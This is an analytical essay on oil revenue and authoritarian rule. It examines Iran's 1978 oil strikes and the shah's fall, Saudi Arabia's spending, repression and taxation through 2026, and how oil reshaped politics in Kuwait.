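After the 1953 coup restored the shah's power, a consortium of Western companies ran the oil industry and shared the profits with his government. Production rose from 1.05 million barrels a day in 1960 to 3.82 million in 1970, according to Brew's *Petroleum and Progress in Iran*, and by then oil revenue had reached $1 billion a year.

In the early 1960s the shah still had to accommodate others, including the landowners who dominated parliament and the countryside. Under American pressure he appointed a reformist prime minister in 1961, and the next January he approved a development plan that Mahdavy, then a government economist, had helped to prepare. But in July 1962 he pushed out the prime minister and sidelined the planners. He then launched the White Revolution, a program centered on distributing land to peasants. Brew regards it as mainly a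 political maneuver that destroyed or co-opted what remained of the traditional elite and the middle-class opposition. It left the shah without serious rivals, but also with few powerful groups that had a stake in his survival.

Mahdavy left the government in 1964 and worked for the student movement against the shah. Brew also reads Mahdavy's 1970 essay as a warning that Iran could face upheaval or even revolution if the flow of oil money slowed.

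The Iranian government's oil revenue rose from about 5 billion dollars in 1973–74 to nearly 20 billion two years later. The later figure was roughly 600 dollars per Iranian, a large sum for the country but far less per person than the small Gulf monarchies received. The shah nearly doubled the spending in his five-year development plan and ordered advanced weapons from the United States. He also paid for new factories, subsidies and a civil service that grew to 900,000 people. Oil covered most of the budget, so he did not have to bargain with merchants over taxes. His government gave cheap credit and licenses mainly to large firms with connections at court. In 1975 he replaced the existing parties with a single official one.

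### Inflation, the bazaar and the mosques

The government spent its new income faster than Iran's ports, builders and skilled workers could meet the demand. In 1977 consumer prices rose by more than a quarter. *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari 2018), a history of the country's oil workers, reports that urban working households spent 19 percent of their budgets on housing in 1971 and nearly 30 percent in 1976. The government then cut spending and credit to slow inflation, and many construction workers lost their jobs. When the authorities tried to bulldoze illegal shacks around Tehran in the summer of 1977, about 50,000 people resisted.

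Scholars disagree about how much of the revolution the economy explains. The sociologist Charles Kurzman points out that other oil exporters, such as Nigeria and Venezuela, went through the same boom without a revolution. Jafari (2014), in *Reasons to Revolt*, replies that this shows only that the economy was not a sufficient cause. That seems right, but then we also have to explain how discontented Iranians organized.

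The shah's opponents had organizations that the government did not fund. The bazaar, the old commercial district of an Iranian city, housed merchants, craftsmen and lenders who lived mostly on private trade. They paid religious dues to clerics, who used the money for mosques, seminaries and charity. The shah did not provide this income, so he could not threaten to cut it off. His officials also gave the merchants a reason to oppose him by blaming them for inflation and fining or jailing thousands of shopkeepers.

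In January 1978, on the shah's initiative, a newspaper printed an attack on Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric. Seminary students in the city of Qom protested, merchants closed their shops in support, and five people died in clashes with the police. Iranians traditionally commemorate the dead after 40 days. Mourners turned these ceremonies into demonstrations, the police killed more people, and those deaths led to new demonstrations 40 days later.

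The demonstrations had died down by June but revived in August, during Ramadan. That month arsonists burned down a cinema in the oil city of Abadan, killing more than 400 people. Much of the evidence points to Islamist militants, but the public blamed SAVAK, the shah's secret police. On September 8 soldiers shot and killed 79 demonstrators in Tehran. Even then, American intelligence forecast on September 28 that the shah would remain in power for the next ten years, as quoted by Jafari in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*.

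### The oil strike of 1978

The oil industry employed about 80,000 of Iran's 3.54 million workers (2.3 percent), or about 160,000 (4.5 percent) including subcontractors' staff. The oil workers' first strikes that autumn were about pay and housing. On September 8, about 200 workers and their families pitched tents outside the gates of the Tehran refinery to demand a housing allowance. After soldiers arrived with two tanks to remove them, 500 of the refinery's 1,500 employees went on strike. Production continued because the white-collar staff kept running the control rooms.

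As strikes spread to the southern oilfields, the government responded as we would expect a rentier state to. The oil company offered housing allowances, and the government raised the salaries of all 900,000 civil servants by 25 percent, at a cost of $1.5 billion a year. The oil strikes had mostly faded by mid-October. But other state employees could see that strikers got results, and more than 50,000 of them walked out on October 5 to demand higher pay and better benefits.

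The next strikes became political. On October 14 soldiers and SAVAK officers entered the Abadan refinery, the largest in the world, and arrested eight white-collar employees at a protest. A spokesman for the strikers complained that an employee with 30 years of service could not bring a match into the refinery, while soldiers came in with rifles. Within days more than 5,000 people in Abadan had stopped work. The oil company conceded a 12.5 percent raise, but many strikers now also wanted an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners. One of their leaders told Jafari that he and others wanted a revolution, so they had hoped the workers would refuse the offer.

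Oil workers cannot simply walk out, because a sudden shutdown can damage a refinery. The workers who ran the refining units at Abadan were the last to join the strike, on October 29. In the oilfields, a few people could disrupt production. One white-collar supervisor failed to persuade the crews of three production units to stop. He knew all three fed the same pipeline, so he and some colleagues closed its valve.

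According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Iranian Oil Crisis*, Iran produced 6.05 million barrels of oil a day before the strikes and exported about 5 million of them. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* reported that 37,000 strikers had cut production to about 1.5 million barrels a day and were costing the government 60 million dollars a day. That is about 1,600 dollars a day for each striker. The shah had told reporters in March that only two or three Iranians in a thousand supported the protests, and the strikers made up about one in a thousand.

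On October 31 the army occupied the main wells and refineries, and the oil company sent about 100 managers and senior staff to break the Abadan strike. The soldiers and staff restored only part of the output, because few of the soldiers knew how to run the equipment. Many strikers kept their wages and company houses by returning on the fifth day and then leaving again, since the law let employers lay off workers only after six days of unexplained absence. In November the shah appointed a military government, which arrested about 200 strike leaders, and by the end of the month most oil workers had returned.

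In December the oil workers stopped work again to demand that the shah leave. The Harvard Crimson's *Iranians Start Work Stoppage* (1978) reported that this slowdown immediately cut output by 2 million barrels a day. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 of the workers resigned. Soldiers forced the crews of two oilfields to work at bayonet point, but within weeks they too went on strike. On January 6 the newspaper *Ettela'at* reported that the country needed about 960,000 barrels a day for the winter, almost four times what it was producing.

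| Period | Barrels a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the strikes | 6.05 million | US government figure, in Heritage Foundation |
| Height of the autumn strike | About 1.5 million | Time |
| Early November, under army occupation | 2 million | Claim by the oil company, in Jafari |
| Start of the December slowdown | About 4 million | Normal output less the cut in The Harvard Crimson |
| Early January 1979 | About 0.25 million | Calculated from *Ettela'at*, in Jafari |

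After falling to 1.5 million barrels, oil production partly recovered in November, and the monarchy survived until after a second, deeper fall. Karim Sadjadpour, an analyst quoted in Al Arabiya's *Workers at Iran's largest oil refinery go on strike amid anti-government protests* (2022), simplifies these events when he says that the first fall brought down the government.

The strike may have hurt the shah more through fuel shortages than through lost revenue. Two months at 60 million dollars a day would have cost 3.6 billion dollars, and a government that had earned nearly 20 billion a year could perhaps have borrowed that much. The shortages had faster effects. On October 21, workers at a depot near Tehran stopped for only a few hours, which must have cost the treasury very little, but thousands of drivers rushed to gas stations and the strike became front-page news. By winter the army and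 the ministries were also short of fuel.

Khomeini then took over the strike. On December 29 he asked Mehdi Bazargan, a liberal Islamic politician, to lead a committee that would persuade the workers to produce enough oil for domestic use. The strikers had elected committees at most workplaces but had no strong national organization to resist him. By late January Bazargan's committee was overseeing almost the whole industry and issuing export permits. The opposition therefore controlled the government's main source of income before it took power. Jafari (2018) argues in *Fluid History* that this allowed Khomeini to determine the outcome of the revolution.

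### The army

The shah had arranged the armed forces so that no part of them could easily overthrow him, a practice called coup-proofing. His commanders reported to him separately and had little practice in acting together. No general overthrew him, which fits Wright and colleagues' finding that oil income protects autocrats from rivals. But the commanders depended on his decisions, and he kept changing course. When he appointed the military government in November, he also assured Iranians on television that he had heard the message of the revolution.

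The soldiers who faced the crowds were largely Iranian conscripts, whereas some Gulf rulers employ foreign recruits. They fired on demonstrators many times, but desertions increased during the winter. The shah left Iran on January 16, and Khomeini returned on February 1. After air force technicians mutinied in Tehran and armed civilians joined them, the commanders declared the army neutral on February 11, and the monarchy fell. The shah had bought the army modern weapons with oil money, but he still depended on conscripts being willing to use them against other Iranians.

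### Explanations of the collapse

Mahdavy had expected trouble if the oil money slowed, and Brew thinks 1979 proved him right. The order of events only partly supports Mahdavy's prediction. Spending cuts caused hardship in 1977, but oil was still flowing at about 6 million barrels a day when the mass protests began, and it stopped because Iranians were already in revolt.

The sociologist Theda Skocpol had to revise her own theory to explain the revolution. She had argued from the cases of France, Russia and China that revolutions break out when foreign pressure cripples a state and peasants rebel, and that nobody makes them deliberately. But Iran had not lost a war, its peasants played little part, and the opposition openly set out to remove the shah. Skocpol's *Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution* (1982) therefore combined two causes. Oil income had left the shah's state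 without firm ties to any social class. The bazaars and mosques gave his opponents money and networks, and Shi'i stories of martyrdom helped them keep demonstrating under fire. Understanding Society's *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014) notes that giving religious ideas this role was a serious departure, because her earlier theory had explained people's actions by their interests.

Her account fits the events up to August 1978 well. It also explains why oil states do not all collapse, since most have weak ties to society but few face an opposition with this much independent organization. It fits the autumn less well. The demonstrations had already faded once, and the oil strikes that did much to revive the movement began over rents and wages. Many of the early strike leaders were leftists. According to Jafari, 35 percent of the delegates on the strike committee in the southern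 city of Ahwaz in November 1978 were Marxists. A state also depends on its society, even if it collects no taxes, when a few tens of thousands of oil workers can stop its income.

In *Hard Times in the Lands of Plenty* (2007), Benjamin Smith anticipated Smith and Waldner's view that institutions decide what oil does to a regime. He argues that the timing of oil income matters most. A ruler who has to build a government without oil money must win allies and create organizations that can collect taxes and deliver support, which will help him in a later crisis. A ruler who starts with oil money can skip this work. Smith's example of the first kind is Suharto, who took power in Indonesia in the mid-1960s with an empty treasury. Before the oil boom, he built a coalition of officers, officials and businessmen and a party machine that reached into the villages. His regime survived the collapse of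 oil prices in 1986 and fell only in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis.

The Iranian record broadly supports Smith, but it also shows that oil can weaken an existing coalition. The shah had allies among the landowners before 1962, and he discarded them when oil revenue was rising and he had American support. Two differences complicate the comparison with Indonesia, and either might explain why Suharto lasted longer than the shah. Indonesia had much less oil per person, and Suharto's army had destroyed the Communist Party, the largest organized opposition, before the boom. Smith also uses statistics from 19 other oil-rich developing countries. But the argument becomes circular if researchers judge the strength of a ruler's coalition by whether he survived, so they need to measure that strength before the crisis.

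In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell argues that oil workers have had fewer opportunities than coal miners to turn their work into political power, which seems at first to conflict with the Iranian strike. Coal miners in Europe and North America won great political influence before the Second World War. They were numerous and worked underground with little supervision. Their coal traveled by rail through a few junctions, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could demand votes and welfare by stopping a whole economy. Oil needs fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace much of the labor of moving oil, and a tanker can change its destination at sea.

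Some of this describes Iran accurately. Close surveillance helped to delay the strike at Abadan, and a strike at the Tehran refinery in 1974 had ended with 50 arrests and the dissolution of the union. But because there were fewer workers, losing each one did more damage. Mitchell's point about flexible supply applies mainly to the countries that buy oil. Iran's exports met about 10 percent of the non-communist world's oil needs, and importers could look for other suppliers, although they paid much higher prices in 1979. The shah had no other source of income on that scale, so the strikers could shut down his government even though they could not shut down the economies of Europe. The failed strike of 1974 suggests that they could do so only when many other Iranians were also in revolt and the authorities could not concentrate on the oil workers.

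### Oil under the Islamic Republic

The revolution replaced one oil-funded autocracy with another. Oil still brought in more than 90 percent of Iran's foreign-exchange earnings in October 1979, NZPA-Reuter reported in *Outlook grim for ousted oil head*, although the new government aimed to produce only two-thirds as much oil as the shah had. The oil workers remained militant, and MERIP's *Iran's Oil Workers* (1980) describes the reception they gave a new oil minister in Abadan as almost riotous.

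The war with Iraq, which began in 1980, helped the government win over or remove its opponents in the oil industry. Many workers volunteered for the front or joined paramilitary groups, and Jafari finds that many accepted the loss of gains they had made in the revolution. The government purged others. Unlike the shah, the new rulers also spent public money on organizations with a strong interest in defending the regime, such as the Revolutionary Guards and religious foundations.

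No later oil strike has had the effect of the 1978 strikes. In 2021 more than 60,000 workers stopped work over pay and contracts, the largest such action since the revolution, according to The Ecologist's *Oil workers strike in Iran*. *Oil Industry Workers Go on National Strike in Iran*, from the Center for Human Rights in Iran, describes how the authorities dismissed activists, screened new recruits and set state-controlled labor organizations against independent unions. In 2022 workers at Abadan struck during nationwide protests. Analysts told Al Arabiya that the regime could not withstand large strikes in the oil industry, but the strikes stayed too small to test this.

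Sanctions have made oil a less reliable source of income for Iran, and in some years the government has collected more from taxes than from oil. According to the trade magazine First Break, a single terminal has handled at least 90 percent of the country's oil exports, so a foreign power could cut off most of the income from them without help from Iranian workers.

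## Saudi Arabia's spending, repression and new taxes

The Saudi royal family responded to the Arab uprisings of 2011 with money and force, and it stayed in power. The shah of Iran had responded to the strikes of 1978 in much the same way, with pay raises and soldiers, but his monarchy fell within months. Both governments used oil money to buy consent and coercion. Salaries, housing and subsidies can leave people with little wish to rebel, while police and prisons make them afraid to. Protests may be equally rare either way, but a government that relies on consent should have more trouble when it cuts benefits. Saudi Arabia has cut some benefits and introduced new taxes since 2014, so we can compare what happened then with what happened when it was giving out money.

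### Spending and protest bans in 2011

King Abdullah returned to Riyadh on February 23, 2011, after three months of medical treatment abroad. By then, crowds had driven out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Abdullah announced benefits for citizens, mainly pay raises, new jobs and loan forgiveness, but no political reforms. The World (2016) put the cost at 10.7 billion dollars. Later estimates were higher, including 36 billion dollars in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2011).

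Some Saudis still called for a "Day of Rage" on March 11 to demand free elections, the release of political prisoners and more freedom for women. Their Facebook group had more than 30,000 supporters, according to MEED (2011), a Middle Eastern business magazine. In early March the interior ministry banned all protests and marches and, according to MEED, promised to use "all means necessary" against them. Index on Censorship's *Saudi Arabia* (2011) reported that the government had also sent thousands of extra troops to the Eastern Province, which has most of the country's oil and much of its Shia minority. Religious authorities issued a decree against demonstrations. On March 11 police deployed in large numbers and no mass protest took place, although smaller protests continued in the east.

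A week later the king announced a second package, which Banque Saudi Fransi estimated at 93 billion dollars, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits*. The table lists the package's main items, drawn from reports by The National, Eurasia Review's *Saudi King Promises Handouts, Reforms, and Jobs* and The World.

| Recipient or purpose | What the king promised in March 2011 |
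|---|---|
| Housing | 66.7 billion dollars for 500,000 homes |
| State employees | Two months' extra wages and a minimum of 800 dollars a month |
| Unemployed people | About 260 dollars a month |
| Interior ministry | 60,000 new jobs |
| Mosques | 130 million dollars for building and renovation |
| Religious police | 53 million dollars for new offices |

The two packages totaled about 129 billion dollars, or 58 percent of government spending that year. The government could spread the cost of the homes over many years, and oil prices were high. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia estimates 2026 revenues at SAR 1.14T, expenditure at SAR 1.31T* lists a 2011 budget surplus of 291 billion riyals, about 78 billion dollars.

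Some of these items both won support and strengthened the state's ability to coerce people. A job in the interior ministry supports a family and adds to the police force. The money for religious institutions rewarded clerics who had condemned the protests, and a further decree banned the media from criticizing these clerics.

Spending alone is unlikely to have kept people at home on March 11, when few marched, because the largest package came after that protest had failed. In his speech, the king thanked the security forces for preventing the protest. The new money may have helped prevent later protests, since opponents had called a second Day of Rage for March 20. That month the government also sent troops to help Bahrain's monarchy put down a much larger uprising.

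### Centralized power and the record on executions

In 2011 different princes still ran the army, the interior ministry's police and the National Guard, a separate force with strong tribal ties. This division was a form of coup-proofing, because a prince who tried to seize power would have faced the others' troops. King Salman succeeded Abdullah in January 2015 and ended this division in favor of his son Mohammed bin Salman, who became defense minister at once and crown prince in June 2017. In November 2017 the authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel over alleged corruption, and the king dismissed the prince who commanded the National Guard.

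Oil prices were low during these years. Wright and colleagues' results suggest that autocrats face more danger from rivals when prices are low, yet the crown prince defeated his rivals. The danger may have been one reason he moved against them, but one case is not enough to establish this.

The government then relaxed many social restrictions, including the ban on alcohol sales, and more women took jobs, but it restricted dissent further, as Semafor's *Saudi Arabia steps up number of executions for second year* (2025) observed. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) counted at least 356 executions in 2025, the most since monitoring began, after 345 in 2024. AFP also counted 356 for 2025 but 338 for 2024, according to News' *Saudi Arabia sets executions record in 2025, putting 356 people to death* (2026).

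Saudi Arabia had executed 211 people in 2026 by mid-November, according to an AFP count reported in UA.News' *Saudi Arabia’s 2026 execution count reaches 211*. At that pace, it would execute about 240 people by the end of the year, a third fewer than in 2025. But a Human Rights Watch spokesman said the upward trend had continued in 2026, according to *Саудитска Арабия*, a Bulgarian version of a Deutsche Welle report.

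The total is a poor measure of political repression, because most of these people had not challenged the government. Human Rights Watch, citing two other organizations, reports that 240 of those executed in 2025 had committed nonlethal drug offenses, and that 188 of the 240 were foreigners. A smaller number of cases were clearly political. In June 2025 the authorities executed Turki al-Jasser, a journalist known for exposing corruption in the royal family. They also executed two Shia men for crimes allegedly committed at 15 and 17, in cases that involved protests and funeral processions. In November 2026 they executed Fadhel Hassan al-Safwani, who had helped organize peaceful protests in 2011.

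Political prisoners are harder to count, because Saudi courts convict critics under broad laws on terrorism and cybercrime. In 2022, an appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at a British university, to 34 years for her posts on Twitter. Other courts later shortened the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. The Saudi rights group ALQST believes the government has used the war with Iran that began in February 2026 to intensify repression. Neil Quilliam of the think tank Chatham House told Deutsche Welle that a direct causal link between the war and increased repression would be hard to prove.

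### Do oil states repress more?

Repression usually costs a government some tax revenue. People who see the police torture their neighbors may be less willing to pay taxes, and people in prison earn little taxable income. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that oil lowers this cost, so governments with oil should repress more. They tested this with data from 141 countries for 1977 to 1999.

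Their main measure of repression adds up four abuses: killings outside the law, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They scored each country from 0, for no abuses, to 8, for frequent use of all four. They classed a country as an oil exporter if fuel brought in more than a third of its export revenue, and in separate models they used fuel rents per head. The models also controlled for income, democracy, population, war, violent dissent, mountainous terrain, the leader's job security and the previous year's repression.

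Being an oil exporter raised an otherwise average country's chance of scoring 4 or more by about 10 percentage points. More than half of this increase came from scores of exactly 4, and the chance of the worst score rose by only 0.1 points. Moving from the lowest to the highest fuel rents per head in the data raised the chance of scoring 5 or more by about 41 points, but hardly any country could make such a move. Because the models include the previous year's score, these are effects within one year and could build up over time.

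DeMeritt and Young think governments stop short of the worst abuses because extreme violence provokes more resistance later, and oil does not prevent that resistance. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The result was more robust for exporters than for rents. When DeMeritt and Young controlled for the generally higher repression in the Middle East and North Africa, exporters still scored worse on all three repression measures they tried, while rents per head remained significant on only one. Exporters also had worse records on killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, whereas higher rents were detectably related only to killing and torture.

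These models mostly compare different countries, so Haber and Menaldo's objection about unmeasured differences in countries' histories applies here too. The models also don't measure taxes, although the theory depends on them. As in the illustration of a ruler's budget, oil reduces the tax a ruler loses through repression only if he also taxes less.

Bader and Daxecker (2015), in *A Chinese Resource Curse?*, compared countries that depended on oil exports to the United States with those that depended on exports to China. They argue that dependence on the United States harmed human rights more. If they are right, oil must affect repression in some way besides making governments less reliant on taxpayers, because that effect should not depend on who buys the oil.

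Taxes and political repression rose together in Saudi Arabia after 2015, which fits DeMeritt and Young's theory badly. But jailing a few thousand critics costs the state very little revenue at any tax rate. The theory works better for the indiscriminate violence they had in mind, which could drive away or impoverish a large share of taxpayers.

### Deterrence or contentment

A measure of repression can miss threats that work. Suppose that 10,000 people in one country want to protest, but all except 10 are too afraid. In another country, only 10 people want to protest. If both governments imprison everyone who protests, each will have 10 political prisoners, and an index that counts prisoners will give them the same score, even though the first country is far more repressive. If fear kept all 10,000 people at home, the first country would appear less repressive than the second.

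DeMeritt and Young tried to compare countries with similar levels of unrest by controlling for riots, guerrilla attacks and assassinations. In a further check, they also controlled for peaceful demonstrations and strikes. These controls help separate governments that repress more from those that simply face more opposition, but they don't measure how many people stayed home out of fear.

Other researchers have studied protest directly. Jonathan Pinckney's *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) found that low levels of oil and gas revenue made major nonviolent campaigns more likely to begin, and high levels made them less likely. *Buying Quiescence* covered 153 autocracies between 1971 and 2016 and found no link between reliance on resource rents and mass mobilization for democracy. These results can be partly reconciled. If a little oil encourages protest and a lot discourages it, a test for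 a steady rise or fall could easily find no link. Pinckney's study also measures whether campaigns begin, while *Buying Quiescence* measures the overall amount of mobilization.

But even a clear link between oil and fewer protests would not show whether people were content or afraid. Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, emphasize coercion, arguing that an autocrat's sources of income affect whether repression ends protests or provokes more. Repression ended the protest movement in Bahrain in 2011, but in Egypt and Tunisia it caused a backlash that brought down the rulers.

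Surveys can measure contentment more directly, but frightened people may hide their opinions. An experiment can reduce this problem by comparing randomly chosen groups, which should be about equally afraid. *Taxes in the Time of Revolution* (Kubinec and Milner, 2024) reports an online experiment with 5,968 Algerians during the Hirak, the mass movement against Algeria's rulers that began in 2019. Kubinec and Milner told some participants about the country's large fuel subsidies and low value-added taxes. Those participants rated the government's performance more highly, as the consent theory predicts. However, the information made wealthier people less willing to protest and poorer people more willing, perhaps because the poor thought others were getting more of the money. Subsidies can therefore improve a government's reputation without making everyone less likely to protest.

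In Andersen, Hamang and Ross's sample, protests for democracy became more common after oil production peaked and revenue fell. This also fits both explanations, because a poorer government can afford fewer police as well as fewer benefits.

There is evidence that both contentment and fear kept Saudis from protesting in 2011. The Carnegie commentary described King Abdullah as popular with most of the population, whatever people thought of the government as a whole. People wanted help with unemployment and the cost of living, and activists were not asking him to step down. But a government confident of this support would have had less reason to ban every march. Protesters in the Eastern Province came out despite the ban and the benefits, and many belonged to a minority that the state had long discriminated against. Most likely, many Saudis accepted the monarchy, while others opposed it but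 stayed home out of fear. The relative size of these groups is unknown.

### New taxes after the 2014 price fall

The price of oil fell from above 100 dollars a barrel in mid-2014 to below 30 in January 2016. The Saudi government reduced its subsidies on fuel and electricity by raising their prices at the end of 2015 and again in January 2018. On January 1, 2018, it introduced a 5 percent value-added tax (VAT) on most goods and services. It raised the VAT to 15 percent on July 1, 2020, after oil prices had collapsed again. Saudis still pay no income tax on their wages.

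The government used cash to soften these changes. In December 2017 it started the Citizen's Account, which pays low- and middle-income households monthly. It also gave way to complaints. It cut state employees' bonuses in September 2016 and restored them the following April. Within a week of the VAT and fuel price increases in January 2018, the king ordered a temporary allowance of 1,000 riyals a month for state employees.

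Non-oil revenue tripled from 166 billion riyals in 2015 to 505 billion in 2025, according to Arab News' *Diversification reshapes Saudi Arabia’s fiscal foundations*. The table shows more recent figures in billions of riyals, mostly from Arab News' *Saudi Arabia posts $22.38bn budget deficit in Q3*.

| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil revenue | 452.4 | 446.3 | 116.5 |
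| Non-oil revenue | 382.7 | 412.5 | 142.6 |
| Non-oil share of revenue | 46% | 48% | 55% |
| Spending | 1,016.8 | 1,103.2 | 343.4 |
| Deficit | 181.7 | 244.3 | 84.3 |

Asharq Al-Awsat's *نمو الإيرادات غير النفطية يعزز مرونة الميزانية السعودية* reported that non-oil revenue exceeded oil revenue in the third quarter of 2026 for the first time since 2020. Taxpayers were still not the main source of income. Oil revenue had fallen by 23 percent from a year earlier, and more than four-fifths of the increase in non-oil revenue came from "other revenues", a category separate from taxes. The government expects to collect 397 billion riyals in taxes in 2026, about a third of its revenue. Foreign residents and companies pay some of these taxes. Oil also funds part of state employees' wages, so the VAT they pay depends partly on oil.

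The new taxes did not lead to representation or to any large movement demanding it. The king still appoints every member of the Consultative Council, which advises on laws but cannot block the budget. Protesters called for free elections in 2011, when the country had no VAT and the government had a large surplus. No comparable protest followed when the government introduced VAT or later tripled the rate.

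The Saudi case can be read as refuting tax bargaining as a general rule. This agrees with Waterbury's view that taxation in the Middle East had rarely led people to demand an accounting from their governments. By late 2026 Saudis had been paying VAT for almost nine years, which seems long enough for such demands to appear.

The other reading is that the kind of tax and the threat of repression have delayed the bargain. An employer or shopkeeper can cause problems for a government by refusing to hand over a tax. A shopper can avoid VAT only by buying less, and pays it in amounts too small to organize a protest around. Saudi Arabia also has no elected assembly to negotiate for taxpayers, and a person who tried to create one would probably go to prison. Even in England and France, bargaining over taxes took generations.

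The delay explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to disprove if any length of silence counts as delay. It would be more convincing if demands appeared when the government relaxed repression without changing taxes, or if a tax on wages provoked more opposition than VAT. Because Saudi taxes and repression have so far risen together, we can't tell what effect either would have had alone.

Tax bargaining can also involve services instead of rights. The Saudi government restored bonuses and paid allowances when people complained, and it may have eased social restrictions partly to win support for its economic program. It can withdraw these apparent concessions whenever it likes. In June 2020, it suspended the cost-of-living allowance for state employees, a month before it tripled VAT. The Saudi record is strong evidence that taxes do not reliably produce representation within a few years, but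 weaker evidence that the country's rulers can ignore how people react to taxes.

### The 2026 war and the budget

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to Xinhua's *Regional tensions put Saudi oil exports under pressure, rattle global energy markets* (2026). Saudi Arabia could divert much of its oil through the East-West pipeline to the Red Sea. Hindustan Times' *The World Needs These Two Middle East Pipelines Now More Than Ever* put the pipeline's capacity at 7 million barrels a day, of which about 5 million could reach world markets.

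At first the disruption increased the Saudi government's oil revenue, which was about 9 percent higher in the first half of the year than in the same period a year earlier. The International Monetary Fund (2026) reported in July that higher prices had more than made up for lost sales, and it expected the deficit to narrow from 5.8 to 3.7 percent of GDP.

The Red Sea route then became dangerous too. On July 20 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, banned Saudi ships from the strait at the sea's southern end, and they later attacked Saudi oil facilities. In September Saudi Arabia shut the pipeline after attacks on its oil facilities, which Al-Monitor's *Saudi running out of oil export options as Iran, allies choke routes* (2026) traced to Iraq. By late November the crown prince was again crediting the pipeline and the western ports with keeping exports going, according to Hürriyet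 Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027*.

Other Gulf states suffered more because they had fewer export routes that bypassed the Strait of Hormuz. In October the IMF forecast that the economies of Kuwait and Qatar would shrink by about 16 percent in 2026 and Saudi Arabia's by 3.3 percent, while Oman's would grow, according to The National's *IMF cuts 2026 growth forecasts for Gulf economies* (2026). Gulf crude exports had recovered to more than 75 percent of their prewar level by September. The IMF still expected the region's combined deficit to widen from 0.8 to 2.3 percent of GDP, according to The National's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026).

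Saudi Arabia's deficit for the first nine months of 2026 was far above the 165 billion riyals planned for the full year, mainly because of higher spending. Subsidies rose by 49 percent, military spending by 9 percent and social benefits by 8 percent, so the government spent more on both winning citizens' consent and security. EnterpriseAM's *Saudi 9M 2026 budget deficit overshoots full-year forecast* (2026) reported that the government borrowed to cover the whole shortfall.

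In November the government raised its estimate of the 2026 deficit to 245 billion riyals, or 4.9 percent of GDP, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027 as growth set to rebound*. This looks optimistic, because the deficit had already reached 244.3 billion by the end of September. The estimate implies that fourth-quarter revenue will be more than 25 percent higher than third-quarter revenue and will almost cover that quarter's spending.

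The government plans to run deficits every year through 2029 (EnterpriseAM, *Saudi deficits set to persist through 2029*, 2026). It can probably afford to, since it expects public debt to be only about 36 percent of GDP at the end of 2027. The IMF's *Saudi Arabia* (2025) recommended taxing vacant land, applying VAT more widely and cutting energy subsidies. But the 2027 budget includes only 17 billion riyals in additional tax revenue and a deficit of 191 billion, so for now the government is mostly borrowing from investors instead of having its citizens pay more.

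## Kuwait's elected parliament and its suspension

The Saudi government introduced taxes without giving taxpayers a say in how it ruled. Kuwaitis, by contrast, long elected the most powerful legislature in the Gulf, although most of their government's income came from oil rather than taxes. Oil still provides more than 80 percent of that income, according to *Will Kuwait's Parliamentary Democracy Be Restored, Reformed, or Repudiated?* (Al Jasser and Brown, 2025). Kuwait is a good test of whether representation requires taxation. Voters first elected the parliament, called the National Assembly, in 1963, and it came back after two long closures. In May 2024 the emir, the country's hereditary ruler, dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution.

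### Merchants who could refuse to pay

Before oil, Kuwaitis lived mainly on pearling and sea trade, which merchant families controlled. The ruling family, the al-Sabah, handled security and relations with the desert tribes and the Ottoman Empire. The rulers collected no direct taxes. Fanack's *Mubarak Al-Sabah and the British Protectorate (1896-1950)* describes how merchants made donations to them in explicit exchange for their services. A ruler who ignored the merchants could lose his income, so he had good reason to consult them.

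Mubarak al-Sabah, who ruled from 1896 to 1915, freed himself from relying on the merchants' donations by building a customs house and charging duties. He also had income from pearling and from date plantations in Iraq. *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly* (Herb 2016) cites a British gazetteer of the time that calls Mubarak's rule "personal and absolute". The merchants now paid a tax but had less power than before, because refusing a donation is easier than evading customs duties. This suggests that people who fund a government gain influence over it only if they can refuse to pay.

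The merchants tried to regain their influence in 1938. The ruler had recently signed an oil concession, and they wanted to stop his family from keeping all the income it would bring. Country Studies' *Persian Gulf States* recounts that they held elections in June for a legislative assembly, which governed for six months. *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement* (Alebrahim, 2021) concludes from its surviving minutes that the assembly made decisions independently of the ruler.

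The ruler had accepted the assembly because the merchants, most of his relatives and the local British agent supported it. Britain, which protected Kuwait, stopped supporting the assembly when it began to take over the oil revenue. The ruler's relatives then helped him close it. Alebrahim criticizes historians, including Jill Crystal, for describing these events as a contest only between sheikhs and merchants. Most Kuwaitis were neither. They included Bedouin, villagers, pearl divers and Shia, and some villagers sided with the ruler. The merchants could claim to speak for Kuwait, but they were a small part of its population, which must have made their assembly easier to close.

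### How oil money replaced the merchants

Crystal (2011), in *Kuwait after oil*, argues that oil revenue let the ruler do without the merchants as political allies. In the 1950s he replaced them with his own family and with supporters in the wider population, who could now share in the oil money. In effect he bought the merchants out of politics by letting them keep privileged access to the new wealth while his family held power.

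The buyout also changed where the merchants' money came from. MERIP's *Class and State in Kuwait* (1985) describes how the richer merchant houses moved into state-linked enterprises as pearling, fishing and shipping collapsed. During the 1960s the country gained four large commercial banks, a government savings bank and a state-controlled insurance company, which helped the rulers steer the local economy. Iran's bazaar merchants, by contrast, had kept their own income.

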